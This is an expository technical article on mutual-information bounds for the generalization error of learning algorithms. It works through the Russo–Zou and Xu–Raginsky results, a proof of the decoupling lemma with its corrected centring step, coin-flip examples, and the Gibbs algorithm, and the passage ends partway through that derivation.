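# Mutual-information bounds on generalization error, and why one training set is not enough to compute them

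## What is generalization error, and what must be known to bound it?

In machine learning, the generalization error of a trained model is the difference between its average error on new data and its average error on its training data. When the difference is large, the model has overfitted, meaning it has adapted to chance features of the training data that will not recur. The training error is easy to measure, but the error on new data is what matters in use. A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on the difference, and adding it to the training error gives an upper limit on the error on new data. Mathematicians have worked on such bounds since the 1970s.

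Daniel Russo and James Zou began a newer line of work in 2016, which Xu and Raginsky extended in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). This work bounds the generalization error using the mutual information between the training data and the resulting model, which measures how much one reveals about the other. An algorithm that retains little information about its training data cannot overfit much. But the mutual information depends on the probability distribution that generated the data, which nobody knows. A practitioner usually has only one training set, which is not enough to determine the value of the bound.

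### The setting

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates the setup with medical records. An example, written Z, is one patient's record, which holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. The data distribution µ gives the probability of every combination of markers and label in the patient population. A training set S = (Z_1, ..., Z_n) consists of n independent draws from µ. A learning algorithm takes S and returns an output W, in this case a rule for predicting the disease from the markers. For a neural network, W would be the network's weights. Each possible output is called a hypothesis, and the set of all hypotheses is the hypothesis class.

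A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores the hypothesis w on the example z. In diagnosis the obvious choice is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population risk is the average loss on new data from µ, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the training set:

L_µ(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)]

L_S(w) = (1/n) · (ℓ(w, Z_1) + ... + ℓ(w, Z_n))

The generalization error is L_µ(W) − L_S(W), the population risk minus the empirical risk. Suppose an algorithm trains a model on 10,000 records and the model misdiagnoses 200 of them, an empirical risk of 2%. On 10,000 fresh records, the same model misdiagnoses 700. That 7% estimates the population risk, so the generalization error is about 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05. The fresh records must come from the same distribution µ as the training records. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so the definition does not cover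 a model trained on one population and tested on the other.

Bad luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of five percentage points on 10,000 records. The standard argument uses sub-Gaussian variables. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. A variable that lies between a and b is (b − a)/2-sub-Gaussian, so a loss between 0 and 1 has σ = 1/2. Averaging n independent losses divides σ by √n, so the average of 10,000 of them is 0.005-sub-Gaussian. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a σ-sub-Gaussian variable differs from its mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−ε²/(2σ²)). For ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.005, this bound is 2e⁻⁵⁰, about 4 in 10²².

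That calculation holds for a hypothesis fixed before anyone saw the records. It fails for W because the algorithm used the records to choose W. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, describe the opposite extreme, an algorithm that ignores S and always returns the same hypothesis. Its empirical risk is an excellent estimate of its population risk. Generalization error therefore comes from the dependence of W on S, and Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, define overfitting as excessive dependence on the particular training set.

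The constant algorithm may still be useless. Xu and Raginsky write the average population risk as the average empirical risk plus the average generalization error. An algorithm needs both terms to be small, but reducing one usually increases the other.

### The algorithm as a random rule

Many training procedures are random. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, often starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches, so two runs on the same S can give different outputs. The theory therefore treats a learning algorithm as a conditional distribution P_{W|S}, which assigns to each training set a probability distribution over outputs. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which, for each training set, one output has probability 1.

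Together, µ and the rule P_{W|S} determine the joint distribution P_{S,W} and the output marginal P_W. P_{S,W} describes the pairs (S, W) obtained by drawing n examples from µ to form S, then drawing W from the rule. P_W is the distribution of W alone, averaged over training sets drawn from µ.

For example, suppose the training set is three flips of a coin, where each example is one flip and µ is the coin's chance of heads. The algorithm returns the majority face as its guess for all future flips, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1. The marginal P_W depends on µ even though this rule doesn't refer to it. The algorithm guesses heads half the time if the coin is fair, but with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 if the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

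The average generalization error also depends on µ. With the fair coin, every guess has a population risk of 1/2. The three training flips all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an empirical risk of 0. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an empirical risk of 1/3. The average empirical risk is therefore 1/4, and the average generalization error is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. For the 90% coin, the average population risk is 0.1224 and the average empirical risk is 0.09, so the average generalization error is about 0.032.

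### Measuring the dependence

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) from a distribution Q to a distribution P is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws x from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show with dice. Let P be a fair die and Q a die that shows only 2, 4 and 6, with equal chances. Each even face has probability 1/3 under Q and 1/6 under P, so D(Q‖P) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. D(P‖Q) is infinite because P gives odd faces a positive probability and Q gives them none. A single 3 would therefore rule out Q, but P could produce any run of even numbers, so no such run could rule it out.

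Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginals, that is, the distribution they would have if they were independent. For the training set and the output it can also take this form:

I(S;W) = average over S of D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W)

The mutual information between the training set and the algorithm's output is the average distance between the distribution of outputs from one training set and the distribution across training sets in general. For example, suppose we flip a fair coin and copy the result. Heads–heads and tails–tails each have probability 1/2, whereas each would have probability 1/4 if the flip and the copy were independent, so their mutual information is ln(2) = 0.693 nats. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.368 nats. Two separate flips have zero mutual information.

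In the majority game, the flips determine the output, so D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W) equals ln(1/P_W(W)). For the fair coin, this is always ln 2. For the 90% coin, it is 0.028 nats when the guess is heads and 3.58 nats when it is tails, with an average of 0.128 nats. The average is low because the guess is nearly always heads, so learning it reveals little about the three flips.

### What different bounds depend on

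The oldest well-known bounds are based only on the hypothesis class. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that predict disease whenever one marker exceeds some threshold has VC dimension 1. These classifiers can label a single patient either way, but given two patients, they can never label the one with the lower reading ill and the one with the higher reading healthy.

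*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on the field, reproduces a theorem that the gap is at most √(C(d + ln(1/δ))/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension and C is a constant. The bound holds for every data distribution µ and for all hypotheses in the class at once, but this generality makes it loose. A large neural network can fit almost any labels, and for networks with far more parameters than examples the VC bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing beyond what is true of any predictor.

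An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing one example from any training set changes the loss on any new example by at most β. For a deterministic algorithm and a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization error is then at most 2β + (4nβ + 1)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), again with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 10,000 training examples, β = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.061. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that the stability condition can be too restrictive because it must hold for every possible value of the data, however unlikely.

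Mutual information depends on both the algorithm and µ. Xu and Raginsky consider this an advantage, since the generalization error also depends on both. In the majority game, by contrast, the VC dimension and the stability constant are the same for every coin. The two possible guesses form a class of VC dimension 1. The stability constant is 1, the worst possible value, because removing one of three flips that split two to one can change the guess. It stays 1 even for a coin that almost never produces such a split.

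| | Fair coin | 90% heads |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension of the two guesses | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform stability β | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information I(S;W), in nats | 0.693 | 0.128 |
| Average generalization error | 0.25 | 0.032 |

Only the mutual information varies with the generalization error. Taking its largest value over all data distributions would remove the dependence on the particular distribution µ, and Xu and Raginsky define a version of stability this way. In the majority game, that largest value is ln 2, which the fair coin attains, so knowing that a coin is lopsided no longer gives an advantage.

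### Data-independent and data-dependent bounds

Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, call a bound data-independent if its value does not depend on the specific training set, and data-dependent if it does. Data-independent bounds are good for planning because they show how many examples a given accuracy requires, but data-dependent bounds are often tighter.

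The mutual-information bound is data-independent because it averages over all training sets, but its value still depends on µ. Suppose the three flips come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information is 0.693 nats if the coin was fair and 0.128 if it was the 90% coin, and the flips could have come from either coin. The VC bound is also data-independent, but anyone can calculate it once the class's VC dimension is known, because it does not depend on µ.

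Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, argue that the most useful bounds must be computable. By this they mean that the bounds depend on the sample at hand and not just on the unknown distribution, and they call only such bounds "data-dependent". They classify the results of Russo and Zou and of Xu and Raginsky as data-independent and not computable from a single training set.

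Their usage is stricter than Hellström and Durisi's. A bound is data-dependent in the full sense only if we can calculate its value from the training set at hand. One of the bounds that Hellström and Durisi call data-dependent contains D(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W) for the actual S. Its value varies with the training set, but it also depends on µ through P_W. After heads, heads, tails, this divergence is 0.693 nats for the fair coin and 0.028 nats for the 90% coin. Hellström and Durisi acknowledge that one must replace P_W with another distribution to get a number.

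### On average, or with high probability

A bound on the average generalization error, such as Xu and Raginsky's mutual-information bound, applies to the average over all the training sets that µ might produce. A high-probability bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of those sets, where δ is a small number the user picks.

The average generalization error and a high-probability bound on it can look very different for the same algorithm. With the 90% coin, three heads (probability 72.9%) give a generalization error of 0.10. Two heads and a tail (24.3%) give −0.23, since the guess does better on future flips than on the training flips. One head (2.7%) gives 0.57, and no heads (0.1%) gives 0.90. The average is 0.032, which is not the error for any training set. The high-probability bound is that the error is at most 0.10 with probability 97.2%.

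How fast a bound grows as δ shrinks also matters a lot. Hellström and Durisi call a bound "high-probability" only if it grows no faster than ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, but it raises 1/δ from 20 to 1,000.

For random algorithms, bounds also differ in how they treat the algorithm's randomness. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, usually hold with high probability over the training set but average over the algorithm's randomness. They suit someone who draws a fresh W for each use. Someone who trains a network once and then deploys it would prefer a single-draw bound, which holds with high probability over S and W jointly. The basic mutual-information bound provides neither guarantee. Someone who knew its exact value still could not tell whether their training set was among the unlucky 2.8%.

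## How does mutual information bound generalization error?

The mutual-information bound came from a problem in data analysis, that of deciding which result to report after looking at the data. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, illustrate it with two imaginary scientists, Alice and Bob. Both have data on 1,000 people: each person's weight at three times, and the activity of 2,000 genes. Alice decides in advance to study the weight change between the first and third measurements, and reports the gene whose activity correlates with it most strongly. Bob plots the data first and sees that gene activity jumps between the second and third measurements, so he studies that period. He then drops the half of the genes that are barely active and reports the strongest correlation among the remaining 1,000.

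Both reported correlations are probably too high, because a gene can rank first partly by luck, and that luck will not recur in a new sample. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Alice used a fixed rule to choose among 2,000 correlations, so standard corrections for multiple testing cover her case. Bob could have ended up with any of 6,000 correlations (2,000 genes times three weight changes), and he made up his rule as he went along, which those corrections don't account for.

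### Choosing what to report

Russo and Zou describe both scientists with the same model. The analyst calculates m numerical estimates, φ_1, ..., φ_m, from the data. Over repeated datasets, the estimate φ_i has mean µ_i, its true value. Here µ_i is a number, unlike the data distribution µ. The analyst reports φ_T, where the index T may depend on the data. Each estimate is right on average, but the reported one may not be, and its bias is E[φ_T − µ_T].

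Training a model fits this description. The candidates are the hypotheses, their estimates are the empirical risks, and their true values are the population risks. The bias is then the negative of the average generalization error.

Write φ for the whole list of estimates. Russo and Zou's Proposition 3.1 is that if each φ_i − µ_i is σ-sub-Gaussian, then

|E[φ_T − µ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T;φ))

They call I(T;φ) the information usage. The true values µ_i are fixed, so φ varies between datasets only through noise, and I(T;φ) measures how much the choice T depends on that noise. If each estimate is an average over n independent observations, σ shrinks by a factor of √n and so does the bound.

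If the analyst chooses T before seeing the data, or chooses it on one half of the data and calculates the estimates on the other half, then T and φ are independent, so the information usage is 0 and the bound correctly gives a bias of 0.

At the other extreme, suppose the estimates are m independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the analyst reports the largest. All the true values are 0, so the bias is the mean of the largest estimate. The estimates determine T, the index of the largest, and by symmetry T is equally likely to be any of the m indices. So I(T;φ) = ln m, and the bound is σ√(2 ln m). For σ = 1, the bound compares with the actual bias as follows.

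| Number of estimates m | I(T;φ), in nats | Bound on the bias | True bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 5.26 | 4.86 |

The ratio of the bound to the true bias approaches 1 as m grows, so no bound of this form could have a smaller constant. If the analyst instead reports one of the top m_0 estimates at random, the mutual information is only ln(m/m_0) nats. For a random pick from the top 100 of 1,000, the bound is 2.15 and the true bias is about 1.75.

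The bound can also be very loose. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who uses φ_1 only as a random number to pick which of the other estimates to report. If there are 1,000 others, independent of φ_1 and equally likely to be selected, the information usage is again 6.91 nats and the bound is 3.72σ. But the bias is 0, because the selection doesn't depend on the values of those 1,000 estimates. The bound is loose because mutual information measures all the information T carries about the whole list, while the bias depends only on what we learn about φ_i from the event T = i.

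### The lemma behind the bound

Russo and Zou's proof goes through the m possible choices one by one. Xu and Raginsky replaced that step with a lemma about any two random variables X and Y. Let X̄ and Ȳ be independent copies, meaning that X̄ has the same distribution as X and Ȳ the same as Y, but X̄ and Ȳ are independent of each other. Let f be a function of both. If f(X̄,Ȳ) is σ-sub-Gaussian, then

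|E[f(X,Y)] − E[f(X̄,Ȳ)]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(X;Y))

Xu and Raginsky call this a decoupling estimate. It bounds how much an average can change when we ignore the dependence between X and Y.

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any distributions P and Q, and any function F for which E_Q[e^F] is finite,

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[e^F]

To see why, we multiply the probabilities under Q by e^F and divide by E_Q[e^F] so that they again add up to 1. We get a new distribution, R. Writing out the logarithms shows that the left side minus the right side equals D(P‖R), which is never negative because it is a KL divergence.

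Now let P be the joint distribution of X and Y, let Q be the product of their marginals, and let F = λf for some real number λ. The divergence D(P‖Q) is then the mutual information, by definition, and the inequality becomes

I(X;Y) ≥ λ · E[f(X,Y)] − ln E[exp(λ · f(X̄,Ȳ))]

The last term involves only the independent copies, and the sub-Gaussian assumption controls it:

ln E[exp(λ · f(X̄,Ȳ))] ≤ λ · E[f(X̄,Ȳ)] + λ²σ²/2

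Write Δ for the difference E[f(X,Y)] − E[f(X̄,Ȳ)], the quantity we want to bound. Substituting the second line into the first gives

I(X;Y) ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2

This holds for every λ, so we can choose the λ that maximizes the right side. The right side is a downward parabola in λ that peaks at λ = Δ/σ², where its value is Δ²/(2σ²). Hence Δ² ≤ 2σ² · I(X;Y), and taking square roots gives |Δ| ≤ √(2σ² · I(X;Y)), which proves the lemma. The argument works for either sign of Δ because λ can be negative.

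We can check the lemma on the noisy copy of a coin flip. X is a fair flip, and Y is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so I(X;Y) = 0.368 nats. Let f be 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. They agree 90% of the time, while independent flips would agree 50% of the time, so Δ = 0.4. Because f lies between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2, and the lemma's bound is √(0.5 × 0.368) = 0.429, slightly above Δ.

### From the lemma to generalization error

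In learning, X is the training set S and Y is the output W. The average generalization error is the difference between an average over dependent S and W and an average over independent copies, S̄ and W̄. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) show this in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* by writing the population risk of a hypothesis as its average empirical risk on an independent training set. The average empirical risk is E[L_S(W)], where W was learned from S, and the average population risk is E[L_S̄(W̄)], where W̄ is independent of S̄.

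The clean way to use the lemma is to apply it to the centred function

g(s,w) = L_µ(w) − L_s(w)

which is the generalization error of hypothesis w on training set s. Under the true joint distribution, the average of g(S,W) is the average generalization error. Under the independent copies we need to know the mean of g and how heavy its tails are.

Fix a hypothesis w and let only the training set vary. Then g(S̄,w) has mean 0, because the empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis is right on average. It is also an average of n independent centred losses, so if ℓ(w,Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian, g(S̄,w) is sub-Gaussian with the smaller constant σ/√n. In symbols,

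E[exp(λ · g(S̄,w))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n))

The right side is the same for every w. We can therefore average the left side over a random W̄ that is independent of S̄, and the inequality survives. So g(S̄,W̄) also has mean 0 and is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, isolate this step as a lemma of its own. Putting σ/√n into the decoupling lemma gives Xu and Raginsky's Theorem 1. If ℓ(w,Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian for every hypothesis w, then

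|E[L_µ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W) / n)

For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I(S;W)/(2n)). With 10,000 training examples, it guarantees an average generalization error of at most 0.05 if the output carries no more than 50 nats (about 72 bits) of information about the training set, which is very little if W is the weights of a neural network. In the majority game, where the algorithm returns the more common face of three coin flips, the bound is 0.340 for the fair coin and the actual average generalization error is 0.25. For the 90% coin, the bound is 0.146 and the actual error is 0.032.

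Banerjee and Montúfar derive the same theorem from an exponential inequality by Tong Zhang that also yields PAC-Bayes bounds, so mutual-information and PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related.

### Why the function has to be centred

In their proof, Xu and Raginsky use the empirical risk L_s(w) in place of g. For each fixed w, L_S(w) is σ/√n-sub-Gaussian, and they infer that L_S̄(W̄) is too. This inference fails because a sub-Gaussian constant limits deviations from the mean, and the mean of L_S(w) is the population risk of w, which differs between hypotheses. When W̄ is random, the variation in these means adds to the variation around each one.

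A two-hypothesis example shows that the claimed sub-Gaussian constant for L_S̄(W̄) can be too small. Suppose the hypotheses have population risks of 0.1 and 0.9, the algorithm returns each half the time, and n = 10,000. For either hypothesis, the empirical risk has a standard deviation of 0.003, which is below the claimed constant of 0.005. But L_S̄(W̄) is near 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.4. A sub-Gaussian constant can never be smaller than the standard deviation, so the true constant is at least 0.4, which is 80 times the claimed one, and more data does not reduce it below 0.4. Using the true constant in the lemma removes the factor 1/√n from the theorem.

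Negrea and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, pointed out the flaw with a more extreme example. Let f(w,s) = w + s, where s is normal and w follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean because its tails are so heavy. The sum is normal for each fixed w, but it has no mean when w is random. They also showed that the printed inference is valid only when every hypothesis the algorithm might return has the same population risk, in which case there would be nothing to gain from learning. Their corrected proof uses the centred function, and Xu and Raginsky's theorem stands as stated. Russo and Zou's argument avoids the problem because it subtracts µ_i from the start.

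*Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) notes that the published counterexamples all rely on unbounded losses. A single loss between 0 and 1 is 1/2-sub-Gaussian however random the hypothesis is, but the printed proof needs the smaller constant for an average of n losses. In the two-hypothesis example, the average is not sub-Gaussian with that constant, even when every loss is 0 or 1.

### Cancelling errors and single examples

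Theorem 1 bounds the absolute value of an average, so positive and negative errors can cancel. In the majority game with the 90% coin, two heads and a tail give an error of −0.23, which offsets some of the positive errors. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average size of the error regardless of sign:

E|L_µ(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(2σ² · (I(S;W) + ln 2) / n)

The extra ln 2 appears because the proof adds the sign of the generalization error, computed from µ, S and W, to the algorithm's output. The sign has two possible values, so it adds at most ln 2 nats of mutual information. Multiplying the error by its sign gives the absolute error, and the lemma applies to that product. Some such term is necessary because an algorithm that ignores its data has zero mutual information, but its empirical risk still differs slightly from its population risk on any particular training set.

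With 50 nats of mutual information, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.0503, slightly more than the 0.05 from Theorem 1. Russo and Zou's earlier version multiplied the information term by 36, which here would give a vacuous bound of 1.8, since the error cannot exceed 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues also bound the average squared generalization error by 4σ²(I(S;W) + ln 3)/n, whose square root here is about 0.071.

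It is also possible to apply the lemma to one training example at a time, as Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, did. The average generalization error is the average over i of the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on example Z_i. Bounding each gap separately gives

|E[L_µ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) · (√(2σ² · I(W;Z_1)) + ... + √(2σ² · I(W;Z_n)))

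This bound is never larger than the one in Theorem 1. Because the examples are independent, the terms I(W;Z_i) add up to at most I(S;W), and because the square root is concave, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average. In the majority game with a fair coin, the output agrees with any given flip three-quarters of the time, so I(W;Z_i) is 0.131 nats. The bound is then 0.256, close to the true 0.25. Harutyunyan and colleagues studied the versions in between, which use random subsets of the training set, and proved that the bound never improves as the subsets grow. The version with I(S;W) remains the usual starting point, and *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) calls it the standard bound.

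### The empirical risks or the whole training set?

Russo and Zou's proposition assumes a finite list of estimates, which in learning terms means a finite hypothesis class of any size. Xu and Raginsky's lemma also covers infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued weights. The two bounds also use different mutual information terms. Russo and Zou use I(Λ(S);W), where Λ(S) is the list of the empirical risks of all the hypotheses on S, while Xu and Raginsky use I(S;W). Xu and Raginsky show that their lemma also proves the bound with I(Λ(S);W), even for infinite classes.

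I(Λ(S);W) is never the larger of the two. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information about something else. The training set determines the list Λ(S), so the list cannot reveal anything about W that S does not. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact difference:

I(S;W) = I(Λ(S);W) + I(S;W | Λ(S))

The last term is the information that the output carries about the training set beyond the empirical risks. It is zero when the algorithm uses the data only to compute the empirical risks, for example when it returns the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk.

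In other cases the difference between I(Λ(S);W) and I(S;W) can be large. Suppose each medical record carries a random ten-digit file number that has no effect on any loss, and the algorithm copies the first patient's number into a weight that the model never uses. The predictions and empirical risks do not change, so neither does I(Λ(S);W), but I(S;W) rises by ln(10¹⁰), or about 23 nats. If I(S;W) was 50 nats before, the bound for 10,000 examples rises from 0.050 to 0.060.

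Russo and Zou found a similar effect in a common statistical practice. Researchers often keep only the biological markers that vary most between patients and then report the average level of one of them. Choosing the marker with the highest variance may use a lot of information about the data. However, for normally distributed measurements, the sample means are independent of the sample variances, so I(T;φ) is zero and the reported mean is unbiased. A bound based on the dependence of T on the entire dataset would be positive even though there is no bias.

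Xu and Raginsky preferred the larger quantity, I(S;W), because it is much easier to evaluate and a better guide to designing algorithms. For instance, they seek the algorithm that best trades off empirical risk against I(S;W), and a relaxed version of this problem leads to the Gibbs algorithm, a well-known randomized rule. They write that they could not have derived it with I(Λ(S);W) as the penalty. The list of all empirical risks, Λ(S), is hard to work with when the class is infinite, whereas S is just n independent draws from µ.

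### Several analyses of the same data

Bob's exploration had three steps, each depending on the ones before. Machine learning is often like this too. A team compares architectures on a dataset, picks one, and trains it on the same data. Suppose that k algorithms run in sequence on the same S, and that each can see the earlier outputs. By data processing, the last output W_k reveals no more about S than all the outputs together, and by the chain rule

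I(S;W_1,...,W_k) = I(S;W_1) + I(S;W_2 | W_1) + ... + I(S;W_k | W_1,...,W_{k−1})

Each term is the information one step reveals about the data beyond what earlier outputs revealed. The terms add up, so we can set a limit on the total and divide it among the steps. With 10,000 examples and a target generalization error of 0.05, the limit is 50 nats. Choosing among 20 architectures uses at most ln 20, about 3 nats, which leaves at least 47 for the training that follows.

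Without a limit on how much the answers reveal about the dataset, an analyst can overfit completely with only two questions. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example in which each question asks for the average of some function over the dataset. The analyst designs the first function so that the trailing digits of its average encode every record. The second function is 1 for the records in the dataset and 0 for everything else, so its average is 1 on the data but close to 0 in the population, provided the population is varied enough.

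Smith admits that example is contrived, but a more ordinary analyst can also get misleading results. Let each record consist of k − 1 yes-or-no features and a label, all of them fair coin flips. The analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the label, then builds a classifier that takes a majority vote of the features that agreed more than half the time. The classifier's true accuracy is 50%, but its accuracy on the dataset is 55% if k is a tenth of n, and 67% if k equals n. In general, if the system answers with exact averages, the error grows like √(k/n) over k questions that depend on earlier answers, but only like √((ln k)/n) over k questions fixed in advance.

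Adding noise to the answers helps, and we can use the information bound to calculate how much. In Russo and Zou's version of the problem, the estimates are jointly normal with variance σ²/n, and the system adds independent normal noise to each answer. Observing a normal variable with variance v_1 through noise with variance v_2 reveals (1/2) · ln(1 + v_1/v_2) nats, which is at most v_1/(2v_2). Russo and Zou set the noise variance for the j-th answer to σ²√j/n, so that answer reveals at most 1/(2√j) nats. All k answers together then reveal at most √k nats, whatever strategy the analyst uses.

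With n = 10,000, σ = 1/2 and k = 10,000 questions, the noise in the last answers has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the selection bias after all the questions is at most 0.071. The error could be on the order of 0.5 with exact answers. Russo and Zou show that the error grows like the fourth root of k with noise, but can grow like the square root without it. The drawback is that the analyst gets noisy answers even to questions that exact averages would have answered well.

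The bound limits only the average error, and Smith warns that mutual information protects much less well against rare events. Suppose an analyst sees one bit about the data and then chooses a hypothesis test that would wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. If the leak is at most one bit for every possible outcome, the chance of a false discovery at most doubles, to 10%. If we know only that the mutual information is one bit, the bound Smith cites rises to 46%, because an average of one bit allows rare outcomes that reveal much more. Xu and Raginsky's own high-probability theorem has the same weakness, so it requires a sample size that grows in proportion to I/δ.

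### The argument for depending on everything

I(S;W) depends on the data distribution, the algorithm, the hypothesis space and potentially the loss function. Xu and Raginsky recommend it for covering "all ingredients of the learning problem". They were addressing a problem, summarized by Harutyunyan and colleagues, that the same neural network can generalize well from one choice of training data and completely memorize another. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis space is the same in both cases, so it must be large enough to cover memorization and is useless when the network generalizes.

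Russo and Zou compare information usage with the VC dimension. They fix the inputs of a two-class problem, so that only the labels are random, and measure the information between the labels and the classifier's predictions on those inputs. If the classifiers have VC dimension d, this information is at most d · ln(ne/d) nats, provided n is at least d. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 that is 79 nats, which gives a bound of 0.063 on the average gap. So a small VC dimension guarantees low information usage, whatever the distribution. The information can be far lower if the data or the training procedure makes some classifiers much more likely than others.

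A random algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in its input can barely change the probability of any output. Such an algorithm has low information usage on every data distribution, even when an analyst is trying to overfit. This is a strong guarantee, but many algorithms without it also have low information usage on the data they are actually run on.

Their simulations of an analyst who reports the largest of 1,000 estimates show the effect of the distribution most clearly. As before, 999 of the estimates are pure noise with standard deviation 1, but one now has a true mean above zero. If that mean is 4, the largest estimate is the real one about 76% of the time. The choice is then much more predictable from one dataset to the next, so the information usage falls from 6.91 nats to about 2.18, even though the analyst's rule and the number of candidates are the same. The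 bound drops from 3.72 to 2.09, and the true bias from 3.24 to about 1.09. But we had to know that the true mean was 4 to calculate the 2.18, and the true mean is what the analyst is trying to find out.

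## How large is the bound in cases that can be worked out?

For some algorithms, the output can contain only a limited amount of information about the training data, which limits I(S;W) for every data distribution µ. For others, we can calculate I(S;W) only if we know µ, and for some it is infinite even though the algorithm generalizes well. The examples below use n = 10,000 training examples unless stated otherwise.

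### A finite class of hypotheses

Suppose an algorithm chooses among k hypotheses. The mutual information between its output W and the training set is at most the entropy H(W), which is the average of ln(1/P_W(W)). Since W has k possible values, its entropy is at most ln k, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is at most √(ln k/(2n)). With n = 10,000, this is 0.019 for 1,000 hypotheses and 0.026 for a million. This limit holds for any algorithm that chooses among these hypotheses, and computing it doesn't require knowing µ.

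A neural network stored on a computer also belongs to a finite class, because each weight takes up a fixed number of bits. But the bound is below 1 only if ln k is less than 2n. With 10,000 examples, the network can have at most about 28,900 bits, or roughly 900 weights of 32 bits each. For a million such weights the bound is 33, which is vacuous.

Xu and Raginsky state the bound with H(W), which can be much smaller than ln k. If an algorithm returns the same one of its 1,000 hypotheses for 99% of training sets, H(W) is at most 0.125 nats and the bound drops from 0.019 to 0.0025. But the 99% depends on µ as well as the algorithm, and it can't be determined from one training set.

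For empirical risk minimization, which returns the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk, the bound also limits how much worse the output is, on average, than the best hypothesis in the class. The lowest empirical risk is at most the best hypothesis's empirical risk, which on average equals its population risk. With 1,000 hypotheses, the output's average population risk is therefore within 0.019 of the lowest in the class.

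Mutual information does much worse at bounding the probability of a large error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of 0.05 or more to 4 in 10²² for one fixed hypothesis, and so to 4 in 10¹⁹ across 1,000 of them. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, give an inequality that converts a KL divergence into a probability. With ln 1,000 nats of mutual information, it limits the chance of such a gap only to about 15%. They improve on earlier inequalities for several other divergences but get the same result as before for KL divergence, and they show that their method gives the tightest bound on a single event's probability that the divergence allows. They also restate a bound that uses maximal leakage, a stricter measure based on how much the output helps someone guess any fact about the data. Maximal leakage is also at most ln k, and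 this bound gives 4 in 10¹⁹ again.

### The Gibbs algorithm

The trade-off that led Xu and Raginsky to the Gibbs algorithm is to minimize

E[L_S(W)] + I(S;W)/β

A larger β > 0 means a smaller penalty on the mutual information I(S;W). Solving this problem requires knowing µ, because I(S;W) contains the output marginal P_W, which depends on µ. Replacing P_W with a reference distribution Q, chosen without the data, gives D(P_{W|S}‖Q). Its average over S equals I(S;W) + D(P_W‖Q), so it is never smaller than I(S;W).

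The new problem splits into a separate problem for each training set s, which is to find the distribution P over hypotheses that minimizes E_P[L_s(W)] + D(P‖Q)/β. Let G_s be the distribution that gives each hypothesis w a probability proportional to Q(w)·e^(−βL_s(w)), and let Z_s be the average of e^(−βL_s(w)) over Q. Writing out the logarithms shows that

E_P[L_s(W)] + D(P‖Q)/β = (D(P‖G_s) − ln Z_s)/β

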